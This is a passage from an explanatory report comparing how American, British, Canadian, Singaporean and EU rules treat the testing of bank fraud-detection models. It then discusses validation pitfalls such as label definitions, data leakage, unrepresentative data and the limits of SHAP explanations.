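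Its reach beyond banks matters for payments because many payment apps and money-transfer companies work under state licences and have no federal banking supervisor. Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 was written with them in mind, so a state examiner may be the first official to ask such a company how it tested its fraud model. A state-chartered bank also answers to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, but state examiners could ask it detailed questions about an AI agent that the federal guidance does not cover.

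The playbook is a resource for examiners and does not create an offence. But PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) described state regulators in November as moving AI into routine supervision, with more concrete expectations about documentation, risk management and consumer protection. SR 11-7 gained much of its practical force through routine examinations, and the playbook could too.

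New York has gone further and made testing before use a legal duty, though not for fraud detection. Part 504 of the state's banking regulations, in force since January 2017, covers systems used to detect money laundering and filters that stop payments to sanctioned people and organisations. It applies to state-chartered banks, New York-licensed branches of foreign banks, and licensed check cashers and money transmitters, but not to national banks.

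These firms must test their monitoring systems end to end, before and after implementation. The tests must cover, where relevant, governance, data mapping, transaction coding, the logic of the detection scenarios, model validation, data input and system output. Testing data mapping before launch is worthwhile because if the country code on a foreign transfer ends up in the wrong field, every rule about high-risk countries may fail silently, however well designed. Sanctions filters need similar tests, including of how well they match names.

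Each year by 15 April, the board or a senior officer must certify that the firm complies with New York's Part 504. In August 2022 the state's Department of Financial Services fined Robinhood Crypto, a cryptocurrency trading firm, $30 million for several violations, including certifying compliance with Part 504 when its program fell short. Executives therefore have a strong reason to ask for the test results before they sign.

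Part 504 does not require a bank to test a fraud model. If one system screens for both fraud and money laundering, the tests may improve both, but they are required only for the money-laundering screening. The regulation also sets no pass mark, such as a minimum share of suspicious payments that a system has to catch, so a firm can comply by testing thoroughly and still have a system that misses many of them. Part 504 does show that a regulator can make testing before use compulsory without prescribing a particular technology.

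### Britain, Canada and Singapore

| | United Kingdom: SS1/23 | Canada: Guideline E-23 | Singapore: AI risk guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) | Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) |
| Status | In effect since 17 May 2024 | Final text September 2025; takes effect 1 May 2027 | Proposed November 2025, with 12 months to adapt after the final text |
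| Firms covered | Banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, if they have permission to use internal models for capital | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and foreign bank branches | All financial institutions that MAS regulates |
| Systems covered | Models of all kinds | Models of all kinds, expressly including AI | AI, including generative AI and agents |
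| Before first use | Independent validation and approval, with a procedure for exceptions | Independent review, approval and checks on deployment, in proportion to risk | Risk assessment and testing, with independent validation for higher-risk uses |

SS1/23 is a supervisory statement, so the PRA cannot fine a bank simply for departing from it. But one of the PRA's binding Fundamental Rules requires firms to have effective risk strategies and risk management systems. If a British bank released an unvalidated classifier, the PRA could treat this departure from SS1/23 as evidence that the bank had broken that rule. It could also question the senior manager responsible for model risk management, because it expects each bank to name one. The PRA expects banks to assess themselves against SS1/23's principles at least once a year, but the OCC's framework does not include this expectation.

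SS1/23 applies only to banks that the PRA allows to calculate capital requirements with their own models, a condition unrelated to fraud. It covers those banks' fraud models too. A digital bank that uses standard formulas for its capital can handle millions of instant transfers a day and still fall outside SS1/23, although the PRA encourages such banks to consider the principles. Payment companies that are not banks answer to the Financial Conduct Authority instead.

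In Canada, the 2017 version of E-23 applies only to institutions that take deposits. The new version, which takes effect in May 2027, will also apply to insurers, and OSFI wrote it with machine learning in mind. It covers a model's design, review, deployment, monitoring and retirement, and the depth of the work depends on how risky the model is. The people who review a model must be independent of those who built it. OSFI also expects banks to check that a model works properly in the live system. This is important for fraud detection because a model that performed well in testing may receive late or missing data in production. Most credit unions are outside E-23 because the provinces regulate them.

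The guidelines of OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, are not statutes, but OSFI can take weak model risk management into account when it rates an institution and supervise the institution more closely as a result. It could therefore object to the unvalidated classifier without waiting for losses or proving a violation of law.

MAS published its proposal on 13 November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026, so details may differ in the final guidelines. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Testing before deployment would depend on that rating. The proposal covers generative AI and agents, so a bank would have to rate and test an agent that closes fraud alerts much as it would a classifier that blocks payments.

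MAS is unusually clear about the legal effect of its guidelines. Breaching them is not an offence and does not bring a civil penalty, but how well a firm observes them may affect MAS's overall assessment of the firm's risk. The American agencies have formally given up most of this practice of attaching consequences to guidance that is not law.

### Does guidance without criticism weaken the checks?

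The case against the American approach is easiest to judge if one separates its premises:

1. Thorough checks before use cost a bank time and money, and part of the benefit goes to other people.
2. Banks do more of this checking when they fear criticism from their supervisor.
3. SR 26-2 reduces that fear.
4. Nothing else replaces the lost pressure.
5. Banks will therefore check their models less thoroughly before use.

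A bank's interests diverge from everyone else's more over scams and false positives than over stolen accounts. American banks generally have to refund customers for transfers that a thief made without permission, so they have good reason to test whether a model catches those. They usually do not have to refund customers who were tricked into sending money, and they lose very little when a model blocks a legitimate payment. Left to themselves, banks would probably test hardest for the frauds they have to refund.

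Banks' own complaints seem to show that supervisory pressure changes their behaviour. The American Bankers Association's 2021 letter describes banks validating systems that they would rather have left alone. The letter does not establish that the extra work improved the systems, and the association thought much of it was wasted.

SR 26-2 is less certain to reduce banks' fear of criticism, because examiners had been under the same formal limit since 2021. But the agencies also dropped the annual review, and the OCC withdrew its handbook booklet. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap other recent policies that raise the bar for issuing and escalating criticism. Together, these changes probably make banks less worried about a thin validation file, even if SR 26-2's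 sentence on criticism would have done little alone.

The claim that nothing replaces the pressure is the weakest of the four. Fraud losses, internal auditors, consumer law and state examiners all push banks towards testing, and a bank with operations in London or Toronto may find it simpler to keep one high standard everywhere. But most of these pressures arise after harm has occurred, and a medium-sized American bank with no foreign business and few complaints may face hardly any of them.

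The Federal Reserve and the other agencies defend tailoring by arguing that similar models can carry different risks at different banks, so a practice that suits one bank may be ineffective at another. Uniform demands also take up validators' time on models that hardly matter. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, applied this reasoning to AI in July 2026, when she called for a lighter touch on low-risk uses, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman*. Banks had been asking for more modest changes. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025) wanted regulators to clarify how the existing guidance applied to AI and preferred "common-sense enhancements" to a comprehensive overhaul.

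Tailoring is useful in fraud detection because delaying a better model lets more fraud through. If the model would stop an extra $20,000 of fraud a day, a validation that delays it by 90 days costs $1.8 million. A supervisor who insists on the full procedure for every small change could easily do more harm than good.

Critics can accept that the amount of checking should depend on a model's risk and still object to the promise not to criticise, which also covers a bank that does too little even for its own level of risk. Britain and Canada both scale their expectations to risk and have kept the ability to object early, so tailoring does not seem to require such a promise. This is the strongest point against the American approach, and the agencies do not answer it in SR 26-2. They would probably reply that examiners cannot be trusted to keep an expectation flexible, and the history of SR 11-7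 partly supports this.

Much of the published criticism, including the commentary in American Banker, is instead about the lack of guidance on generative and agentic AI. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks are still obliged to deal with the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is less concerned about the lack of rules because examiners already have tools they can use. The state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

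Examinations in 2026 offer some evidence that federal supervisors are still paying attention to banks' use of AI. In June, Reuters reported that regulators were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, which PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) also covered. By October, three top American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced models, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The questions included whether banks use Chinese technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

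Supervisors can evidently ask hard questions without a binding rule. But these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the questions they describe are about cyberattacks and runaway AI agents. An examiner could ask all of them without opening the validation report for a fraud classifier. The accounts also leave out what happens when a bank gives a bad answer, which is the main point in dispute.

The number of examiners' findings about model risk before and after April 2026 would be better evidence, as would the share of fraud models that went live before validation was complete. Examination reports are confidential, so outsiders may not see either figure for a long time. It is also early to judge, because many of the fraud models now in use were validated while SR 11-7 was in force, and the people who learned validation under it are still doing the work.

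## Fraud-rate limits and testing duties in European Union law

While the American, British, Canadian and Singaporean standards mostly concern how a bank checks a model, European Union law also sets consequences for high fraud rates. A payment provider, such as a bank or a licensed payment company, may let customers make some online payments without extra proof of identity, but only if its measured fraud rate is low enough. If the rate stays too high for two quarters in a row, the provider loses this permission.

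The extra proof, called strong customer authentication, requires two of three kinds of evidence: something only the customer knows, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. This makes a stolen card number much less useful. But merchants lose sales when some honest customers mistype the code or give up, so providers have a good commercial reason to want the exemption.

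### When a provider may skip authentication

The exemption is in Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), under the heading *Transaction risk analysis*. It applies to remote payments, most of which people make online. The payment must fall within an amount band, the provider's fraud rate for that type of payment must be no higher than the band's reference rate, and a real-time analysis must find no warning signs. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the reference rates:

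| Payments up to | Reference rate for card payments | Reference rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

These rates are still in force. The Commission amended the regulation in 2022 to make it easier for customers to view their accounts through other companies' apps, but did not change the rates. No provider can use this exemption for a payment above €500, however low its fraud rate is.

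The provider calculates its rate separately for cards and for transfers, over a rolling period of 90 days:

Fraud rate = value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments of the same type

Fraud counts in full towards the fraud rate even if the provider later recovers the money. The rate covers both authenticated payments and those that skipped authentication under an exemption, as Better Regulation's *Calculation of fraud rates* sets out. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the EU's technical rules for banks, confirmed that there was no transitional period when the regulation took effect on 14 September 2019, so a provider already needed a low enough rate to use the exemption on the first day.

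According to a separate answer from the EBA, either the acquirer or the customer's bank may use the exemption for a card payment, and only the one that uses it has to meet the reference rate. An acquirer with a low fraud rate can therefore request the exemption even if the customer's bank has a high rate, though that bank can still insist on authentication.

The real-time analysis has to look for six warning signs:

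- abnormal spending or behaviour by the customer
- unusual information about the customer's device or software
- malware in the authentication session
- a known fraud scenario
- an abnormal location for the customer
- a high-risk location for the payee

The provider must also give each payment a risk score that combines several factors, including the customer's earlier spending, the payment history of all its customers and any abnormal pattern in this customer's payments. If the provider supplied the device or software, it must also consider where the payer and the payee are.

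The regulation does not require machine learning, so a hand-built scoring formula could qualify. A provider that uses a classifier also needs a separate check for each of the six signs, because any one of them rules out the exemption. A classifier weighs signals against one another, so a familiar device and a small amount may outweigh a strange location and produce a low score. Testing the classifier alone would not show whether the separate checks work.

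### A provider's fraud rate over four quarters

Suppose a provider handles €400 million of remote card payments each quarter. The figures below use calendar quarters for simplicity.

| Quarter | Fraud | Fraud rate | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €200,000 | 0.050% | Available up to €250 |
| Second | €280,000 | 0.070% | Still available up to €250, but the provider must report to its supervisor |
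| Third | €300,000 | 0.075% | Lost between €100 and €250, still available up to €100 |
| Fourth | €220,000 | 0.055% | Available again up to €250, once the provider has notified its supervisor and shown evidence |

In the first quarter the provider is below the 0.06% limit for the €250 band but far above the 0.01% limit for the €500 band. To reach the €500 band, it would have to cut fraud from €200,000 to €40,000. It is only €40,000 below the limit for the €250 band, a margin that a gang could use up with 200 fraudulent purchases of €200 each.

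When the fraud rate first exceeds the limit, Article 20 of the Delegated Regulation requires the provider to report this immediately and describe how it will bring the rate down. The provider may keep using the exemption at this stage. After a second consecutive quarter above the limit, it must immediately stop using the exemption in the affected band. It may still use the exemption in the lower band, because its rate of 0.075% is below that band's limit of 0.13%. It may use the exemption in the affected band again after one quarter at or below the limit.

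The provider can use the time between the first warning and the loss of the exemption to adjust its model or add rules. However, customers may face elevated fraud for six months before the provider has to change anything. Label delay can lengthen this period, because a customer who takes six weeks to notice a theft may report it after the provider has first calculated that quarter's rate.

### What a fraud rate reveals about a model

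A limit on the fraud rate has advantages over a review of documents. It is based on money that criminals actually took, it applies for as long as the provider uses the exemption, and the supervisor does not have to understand the model. A provider whose customers are losing too much money cannot pass on the strength of a good validation report. But the rate reflects all of the provider's controls, not only the model.

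Suppose the provider exempts €40 million of its €400 million of payments from authentication, and loses 0.3% of that, or €120,000, to fraud. Fraud on the other €360 million, which is authenticated, is 0.02%, or €72,000. The overall rate is 0.048%, within the 0.06% limit for the €250 band, but the rate on the exempted payments is five times that limit. The low fraud rate on authenticated payments can therefore hide a poor model for choosing exemptions. Providers must record fraud every quarter with a breakdown by exemption, so a supervisor can detect the problem by requesting those figures.

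The fraud rate is even less informative about how honest customers are treated. Suppose two providers each receive €400 million of legitimate payments and €400,000 of attempted fraud, and their models each stop half the fraud. The first provider also refuses €1 million of legitimate payments, while the second refuses €20 million. Their fraud rates are 0.050% and 0.053%. The calculation excludes refused payments, so the second provider can refuse twenty times as much legitimate business and qualify for the same exemption.

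A fraud rate can also rise when the model has not got worse. If criminals steal a large retailer's card data, every bank whose customers shopped there may see more fraud. A provider that replaces its model keeps the exemption it earned with the old one, because the regulation does not restart the 90 days. The new model's mistakes may take weeks to appear in the fraud rate.

A review of the model itself can find problems that the fraud rate does not show. Before the model affects any customer, reviewers can test it on the exempted payments alone, count its false positives on past data and look for faulty inputs. They cannot know how criminals will respond to it, so a fraud model needs a rate limit as well as a review.

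The EU regulation requires providers that use the exemption to have their methodology, model and reported fraud rates audited every year. The auditor must have expertise in payments and IT security and be operationally independent, but may work for the provider. An external auditor must conduct the audit in the first year a provider uses the exemption and at least every three years after that. The yearly audit is a firmer duty than anything in SR 26-2, which no longer includes even an expectation of annual review. However, the EU regulation does not set a minimum recall or a maximum number of false positives, and a provider that changes its model just after an audit may use the changed model for almost a year before the next audit.

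### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is close to replacing the law behind these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation, which is not yet law. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on the regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and Parliament has listed a final vote for 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

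The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* that the Payment Services Regulation enters into force 20 days after publication and that most of it applies 21 months later. If it is published in January 2027, most of it would apply from around November 2028. The 2018 reference rates continue to apply until then.

Article 83 of the final compromise text, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires the payer's provider to monitor every payment before executing it, and the payee's provider to do so before making the money available. The 2018 regulation already requires providers to monitor payments, but it expressly requires real-time analysis only for the low-risk exemption. The new text keeps the existing list of factors that monitoring must consider at a minimum, such as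 the amount, stolen credentials and known fraud scenarios.

The larger change is the need to prove that a payment was monitored. If a provider did not monitor a payment and the payer lost money, the provider is liable. The payer's bank also has to refund the payment if it cannot show the payer that both providers monitored it. It therefore depends partly on records held by the payee's bank, though it can claim the money back if that bank was at fault. Berryman's *The monitoring you have to prove* (2026) concludes that card issuers could no longer rely only on evidence that the customer passed an authentication check, and would need a record of what the bank assessed and when.

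Before releasing a new model, a bank would therefore have to test its logging as well as its accuracy. If the model timed out on one payment in 10,000 and those payments went ahead without a score, a bank handling 2 million payments a day would have no evidence of monitoring for 200 of them, unless another control covered them. But a bank could satisfy this part of the law with a weak model that ran every time, because it would have to prove only that monitoring took place, not that it was effective.

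The text also limits the data that a provider may process for monitoring. The payer's bank may use the customer's typical behaviour, account history, device and session data, details of the payment and the payee, and information that other providers share about suspected fraud. It may use each of these only where necessary. A developer could add other data, such as the customer's social media activity, only if it fell into one of these categories.

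The most important provision for anomaly detection in the Council of the EU text is that an unusual payment order is not "by itself" an objectively justified reason to suspect fraud. A bank could still use an isolation forest to select payments for review, but to refuse an unusual payment such as a house deposit, it would need a further reason, for example that other banks have linked the receiving account to fraud.

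For instant transfers, the payer's bank must notify the payer of a refusal within ten seconds of receiving the order and normally give specific reasons. A fraud score is not a specific reason, so the software has to produce a usable explanation almost as fast as it makes the decision. If the payee's bank has "clear and incontrovertible" reasons to suspect fraud, it must withhold the money from its customer and send it back. If it fails to do so, the payer bears no loss unless the payer acted fraudulently.

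The regulation also changes which frauds cost banks money. The Portugal Brief explains that a bank would have to refund a consumer tricked by someone posing as that bank, provided the consumer promptly reports the fraud to the bank and the police. The bank could refuse if it had good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the consumer. The rule would not cover scams in which the caller poses as a relative or a police officer. Banks will probably test their models more thoroughly against impersonation of the bank than against these other scams, even though the payments may look similar.

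The future of the reference rates is undecided. The Council of the EU text gives the EBA a year after entry into force to draft new technical standards. These must specify when a payment counts as low-risk, which methodologies and models providers use for the analysis, how to calculate fraud rates and how to divide them between issuers and acquirers. They must also contain "detailed and proportionate" audit and reporting requirements. The EBA could therefore change the limits, or say much more about the models than it does now.

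### System changes under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on the reliability of financial firms' computer systems, has applied to banks and payment companies across the EU since 17 January 2025. Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their systems in a controlled manner. This covers changes to software, hardware and security parameters, so the rule applies to a new fraud model.

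Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774, which sets more detailed rules under DORA, requires the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it or carry it out. The firm must also plan how to abandon the change or recover if it fails. In an emergency, the firm can make the change first, but must document, assess and approve it afterwards. A fraud team can therefore lawfully introduce a new rule on the day a scam appears.

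Tests of the imaginary bank's new classifier should check whether it receives the right data, whether it responds in time on the busiest shopping day of the year, and whether staff can switch back to the old model. If the live system leaves the device field blank, for example, the classifier may treat every customer as unknown.

DORA is less clear about changes that don't alter the code. Retraining a classifier on newer payments changes its decisions, as does raising the threshold. The safer reading is that the firm has to test and approve both, since a fraud filter's threshold is fairly obviously a security parameter. This reading is harder to apply to a detector that adjusts its own threshold in use. The firm could hardly approve each adjustment, but it could approve the limits within which the threshold may move.

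Under the detailed rules, test systems should normally hold only customer data that the firm has anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised, with exceptions for specific tests over a limited time. Pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each customer's name, suit fraud models much better than randomised data, because a model could not learn what is normal for each customer if the firm shuffled payments among them at random.

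DORA sets no accuracy standard for fraud models. A firm could test the installation thoroughly, have independent managers approve it, and still deploy a classifier that misses most fraud. The yearly audit would examine the model only if the firm used the low-risk exemption.

### The fraud exception in the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and show adequate accuracy before the system goes into use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 5(b) includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

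Legislators explained in recital 58, part of the Act's introductory text, why they classed credit scoring as high-risk. A score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home, electricity or a phone contract, and it can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. About fraud, they stated only that systems "provided for by Union law" to detect it in financial services should not count as high-risk. The wording suggests that they saw fraud detection as something other EU laws already require and govern. Supporters of the exemption can add that criminals adapt quickly, and that a heavy procedure before each new model would leave customers exposed for longer.

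The main objection is that a fraud model can also cut people off from essential services. Someone whose account the bank freezes may be unable to pay the rent, which is arguably worse than being refused a loan. There is a strong case that other EU laws already cover the risk of stolen money, but they do not fully address the risk of wrongly blocking customers. The fraud-rate limit does not count refused payments, and DORA is about the reliability of systems. The new Payment Services Regulation will help somewhat by requiring reasons for refusals, but it does not require a provider to test whether its model blocks some groups of customers more often than others.

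A lender may use one system both to detect invented identities in loan applications and to judge whether real applicants will repay. The exception covers the first purpose, but calling the whole system fraud detection should not exempt the second. Likewise, a bank that reuses its payment-fraud score to set overdraft limits would be wise to assess the new use as credit scoring.

Fraud models are still subject to data-protection law despite the exception. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them in some cases, and its introductory text lists fraud monitoring authorised by law as an example. Even then, the customer must have suitable safeguards. A frozen account is much more likely to count as a significant effect than a declined purchase that the customer can make with another card.

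### bunq against De Nederlandsche Bank

A Dutch case about money laundering, not payment fraud, shows how a court may treat a supervisor's objections to a bank's data-driven checks. The online bank bunq relied heavily on data analysis to understand its customers, whereas a traditional bank would ask them more questions at the start. It inferred much of what it needed to know about why a customer opened an account from the type of account and the customer's later behaviour, including how they compared with similar customers. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and supervisor, found that these methods did not satisfy the Dutch anti-money-laundering act and told bunq to correct them.

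On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, ruled largely in bunq's favour on its methods. The act prescribes what a bank must achieve but leaves it considerable freedom in how. DNB could not reject bunq's approach merely because it differed from the usual one. It had to show that the approach failed to meet the act's requirements, and it had not done so on the central points. The tribunal sided with DNB on some other shortcomings, including bunq's checks on where some politically exposed customers, such as senior officials, got their money.

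The tribunal decided that the supervisor had not proved its case under a law with open-ended requirements. It did not test the accuracy of bunq's algorithms or approve them for other banks, so the many news reports that presented the ruling as a victory for artificial intelligence overstated it.

The ruling does not bind courts outside the Netherlands, but its reasoning could matter for fraud models. If the law left the choice of method open, a supervisor would have a weak case if it objected only that a bank's monitoring used an unfamiliar type of model. It would need evidence that the bank had missed fraud, relied on unreliable data or refused customers without good reason. If the EBA prescribes methods in its new standards, supervisors will have a stronger basis for objecting, and banks will have less room to experiment. Customers seeking a refund under the new regulation would have a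 much easier case than DNB had, because the bank would have to prove that it had monitored the payment.

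## Reviewing a model's design and whether it can be explained

Managers deciding whether to let a fraud model act on payments need evidence of what is wrong with it, as do supervisors who object to it. Tests on past payments provide some of that evidence. Reviewers have to get the rest by examining what data the developers used, how they built the model and why they expected it to work.

### Conceptual soundness

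In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC called this part of validation "evaluation of conceptual soundness", which meant assessing the quality of a model's design and construction. Reviewers read the developers' documents, checked the evidence for each method and input, and compared the design with alternatives. They also checked whether the developers' judgements were consistent with published research and sound industry practice.

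SR 26-2 keeps the term but drops the reference to published research. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now say that evaluating a model's theory may be important in some cases, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. Interpretability measures describe how the inputs affect the score, and benchmarking compares the model with another one. These alternatives suit fraud detection because no theory predicts what thieves will try next.

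A model can get excellent test results without being conceptually sound. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) uses PaySim, a public set of about 6.4 million simulated mobile-money transactions (from a different simulator than PixSim). An early version of its model scored 0.998 out of 1 on average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, because it had found a quirk of the simulator that reveals which transactions are fraudulent. A bank that looked only at this score might have approved a model that was nearly useless on real payments.

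### What counted as fraud, and who decided

A supervised model learns whatever its labels define as fraud. In the card data that *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) describes, investigators consult the cardholder and label a payment fraudulent only if someone else made it. That definition works for stolen cards but misses scams in which a swindler tricks a customer into sending money. If a bank used it to train a model for instant transfers, these payments would be labelled legitimate because the customer made them, and the model would learn to treat similar payments as safe.

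Many fraud labels come from chargebacks, the disputes through which cardholders get their money back. According to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020), chargebacks usually arrive nearly a month after the payment. They also miss frauds that cardholders never notice and include some disputes about disappointing goods.

*Modeling Users' Behavior Sequences with Hierarchical Explainable Network for Cross-domain Fraud Detection* (2022) uses data from an online retailer that labels as fraud both disputed payments and payments that resemble them in device and card details. This can catch frauds that nobody reported. But if someone uses a stolen card on a family's shared tablet, the family's own purchases may be labelled as fraud too. If the model also takes the device as an input, it can do well in tests simply by relearning the labelling rule.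 Reviewers should sample the labelled payments and find out who or what labelled each one.

### Inputs that are missing when the payment arrives

The bank must have every input at the moment of scoring. The card data used in *Credit card fraud detection through parenclitic network analysis* (2017) includes the average fraud rate across all cards in the last 50,000 transactions. At the imaginary bank, which handles 2 million payments a day, that covers about 36 minutes. A developer working with last year's data can calculate this rate because victims have since reported the thefts. When scoring a live payment, the bank would know about hardly any of the fraud from the past 36 minutes. The input would therefore stay near zero during an attack, and the model would score payments as if there were little fraud.

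The bank can avoid this by recording when each label arrived and calculating past inputs only from the labels it had at the time. The dataset also includes the score from the bank's existing fraud system. A new model that relies on this score loses an input if the bank switches that system off.

### Inputs that leak the answer

Data leakage occurs when a model's training or test data contain information about the answer that the model will not have in real use. The late fraud rate is one example. Another is in PaySim, where each transaction includes the sender's balance before and after. *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification* (2023) points out that a rule calling a transaction fraudulent if its amount equals the sender's opening balance is exceptionally accurate. The rule works because PaySim's simulated thieves empty accounts, which real thieves often don't do.

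*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* therefore excludes the sender's two balances but keeps the recipient's, which did not have the same almost fixed relationship with the fraud label. A reviewer might still object because, according to *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025), PaySim's documentation warns about all four balance columns.

Developers can also cause leakage when they prepare the data. Because fraud is rare, many use SMOTE, which creates artificial frauds by blending similar real ones. If they do this before separating the training data from the test data, some artificial frauds in the test data will be blends of frauds the model has already seen. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) describes a model deliberately built with this flaw and expected to beat many published ones. Developers can avoid the flaw by separating the data first and adding artificial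 frauds only to the training data.

### Customers unlike the bank's own

*Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk Detection* (2026) develops a method for mobile payments in Bangladesh but tests it on PaySim, a simulator based on a real African mobile-money service, according to *ECSEL* (2026). The Bangladesh paper treats PaySim as a proxy for the types of transaction and the rarity of fraud, not for how fraud happens locally. That is reasonable for research, but using such a model on real customers could cause serious errors. For example, it could flag a garment worker who sends home a whole month's wages on payday, because the thieves simulated in PaySim also empty accounts.

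Under SR 11-7, developers had to identify, justify and document any proxy data they used. Reviewers can compare the training data with the bank's recent payments, for instance by amount, hour and account age. Even a bank's own data can be unrepresentative. A bank that has just launched a student account, for example, has almost no history of how students pay.

### Extreme inputs

SR 11-7 also recommended testing a model with extreme inputs, to find where it stops working, and with small changes in inputs, to see whether they caused large changes in the output. The sections of SR 26-2 on development and validation do not repeat this advice. It is still good advice for fraud models, because thieves look for payments that a model handles badly.

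Anomaly detectors that compress and reconstruct payments can miss the payments they should catch. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that these detectors can perfectly reconstruct data far outside the normal range. For example, a simple detector might compress two inputs, the amount of a payment and the total sent that day, into one number. If the total is usually twice the amount, the detector learns that ratio. It then perfectly reconstructs both a $40 payment on an $80 day and a $400,000 payment on an $800,000 day, so it gives both an anomaly score of zero. Bouman and Heskes found related failures in experiments with more complex networks.

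Decision trees have a different weakness. Above the highest amount at which any tree splits the data, the amount no longer affects the score, so otherwise identical payments of $50,000 and $5 million may get the same score. A separate ceiling on amounts guards against both problems.

### How SHAP divides up a score

Reviewers also want to know which inputs a model relies on. A common tool for this is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between a payment's score and the average score. The share of input *i* is:

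φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. The vertical bars mean the number of inputs in a group. The term v(S) is the model's expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The formula takes a weighted average of how much the expected score changes when *i* joins each group.

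Suppose a model gives 80 points out of 100 to an unusually large payment from a new device to a new payee.

| Inputs known | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Device | 8 |
| Payee | 5 |
| Amount | 5 |
| Device and payee | 41 |
| Device and amount | 17 |
| Payee and amount | 14 |
| All three | 80 |

Knowing the device adds 6 points if nothing else is known, 36 if the payee is known, 12 if the amount is known and 66 if both are. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3:

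φ(device) = 6/3 + 36/6 + 12/6 + 66/3 = 32

The same calculation gives 29 for the payee and 17 for the amount. The three shares add up to 78, which is the payment's score minus the average score of 2.

### What SHAP shows and does not show

A reviewer can average the size of these shares over thousands of payments to see which inputs matter most to the model. This can expose a design fault. For example, if the sender's balance dominated a PaySim model, the reviewer would have good reason to suspect leakage.

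The shares for a single payment are easier to misread. The new device contributed 32 points, but the same payment from a familiar device would probably score about 66 points lower, because the expected score without knowing the device is only 14. SHAP divides the credit for joint effects among the inputs, so an input's share does not predict how the score would change if that input changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the shares do not generally show cause and effect either.

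The result also depends on how the software handles unknown inputs. It can fill them in with values from random payments or only with values that plausibly go with the known inputs. Sarpong and Commey explain that the two approaches generally give different answers unless the inputs are independent. Inputs in payments rarely are independent. For example, random filling might combine a two-day-old account with two years of payment history, so the explanation would rest partly on payments that could not exist.

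*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can assign importance to an irrelevant input and none to a relevant one. The proof does not show how common such cases are in fraud models. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that fixing the mathematical problems with Shapley values adds complications, such as the need for causal reasoning.

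SHAP's reliability also varies with the type of model. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, measured how consistently it ranked the inputs across 30 samples of data. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, boosted trees scored 0.99 and a neural network that reads payments in sequence scored 0.50. A third model, which links related payments in a network, scored 1.00, but the explanation covered only its final layers. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) points out another drawback of the dataset, which is that most of its inputs are anonymised, so SHAP's results are hard to interpret.

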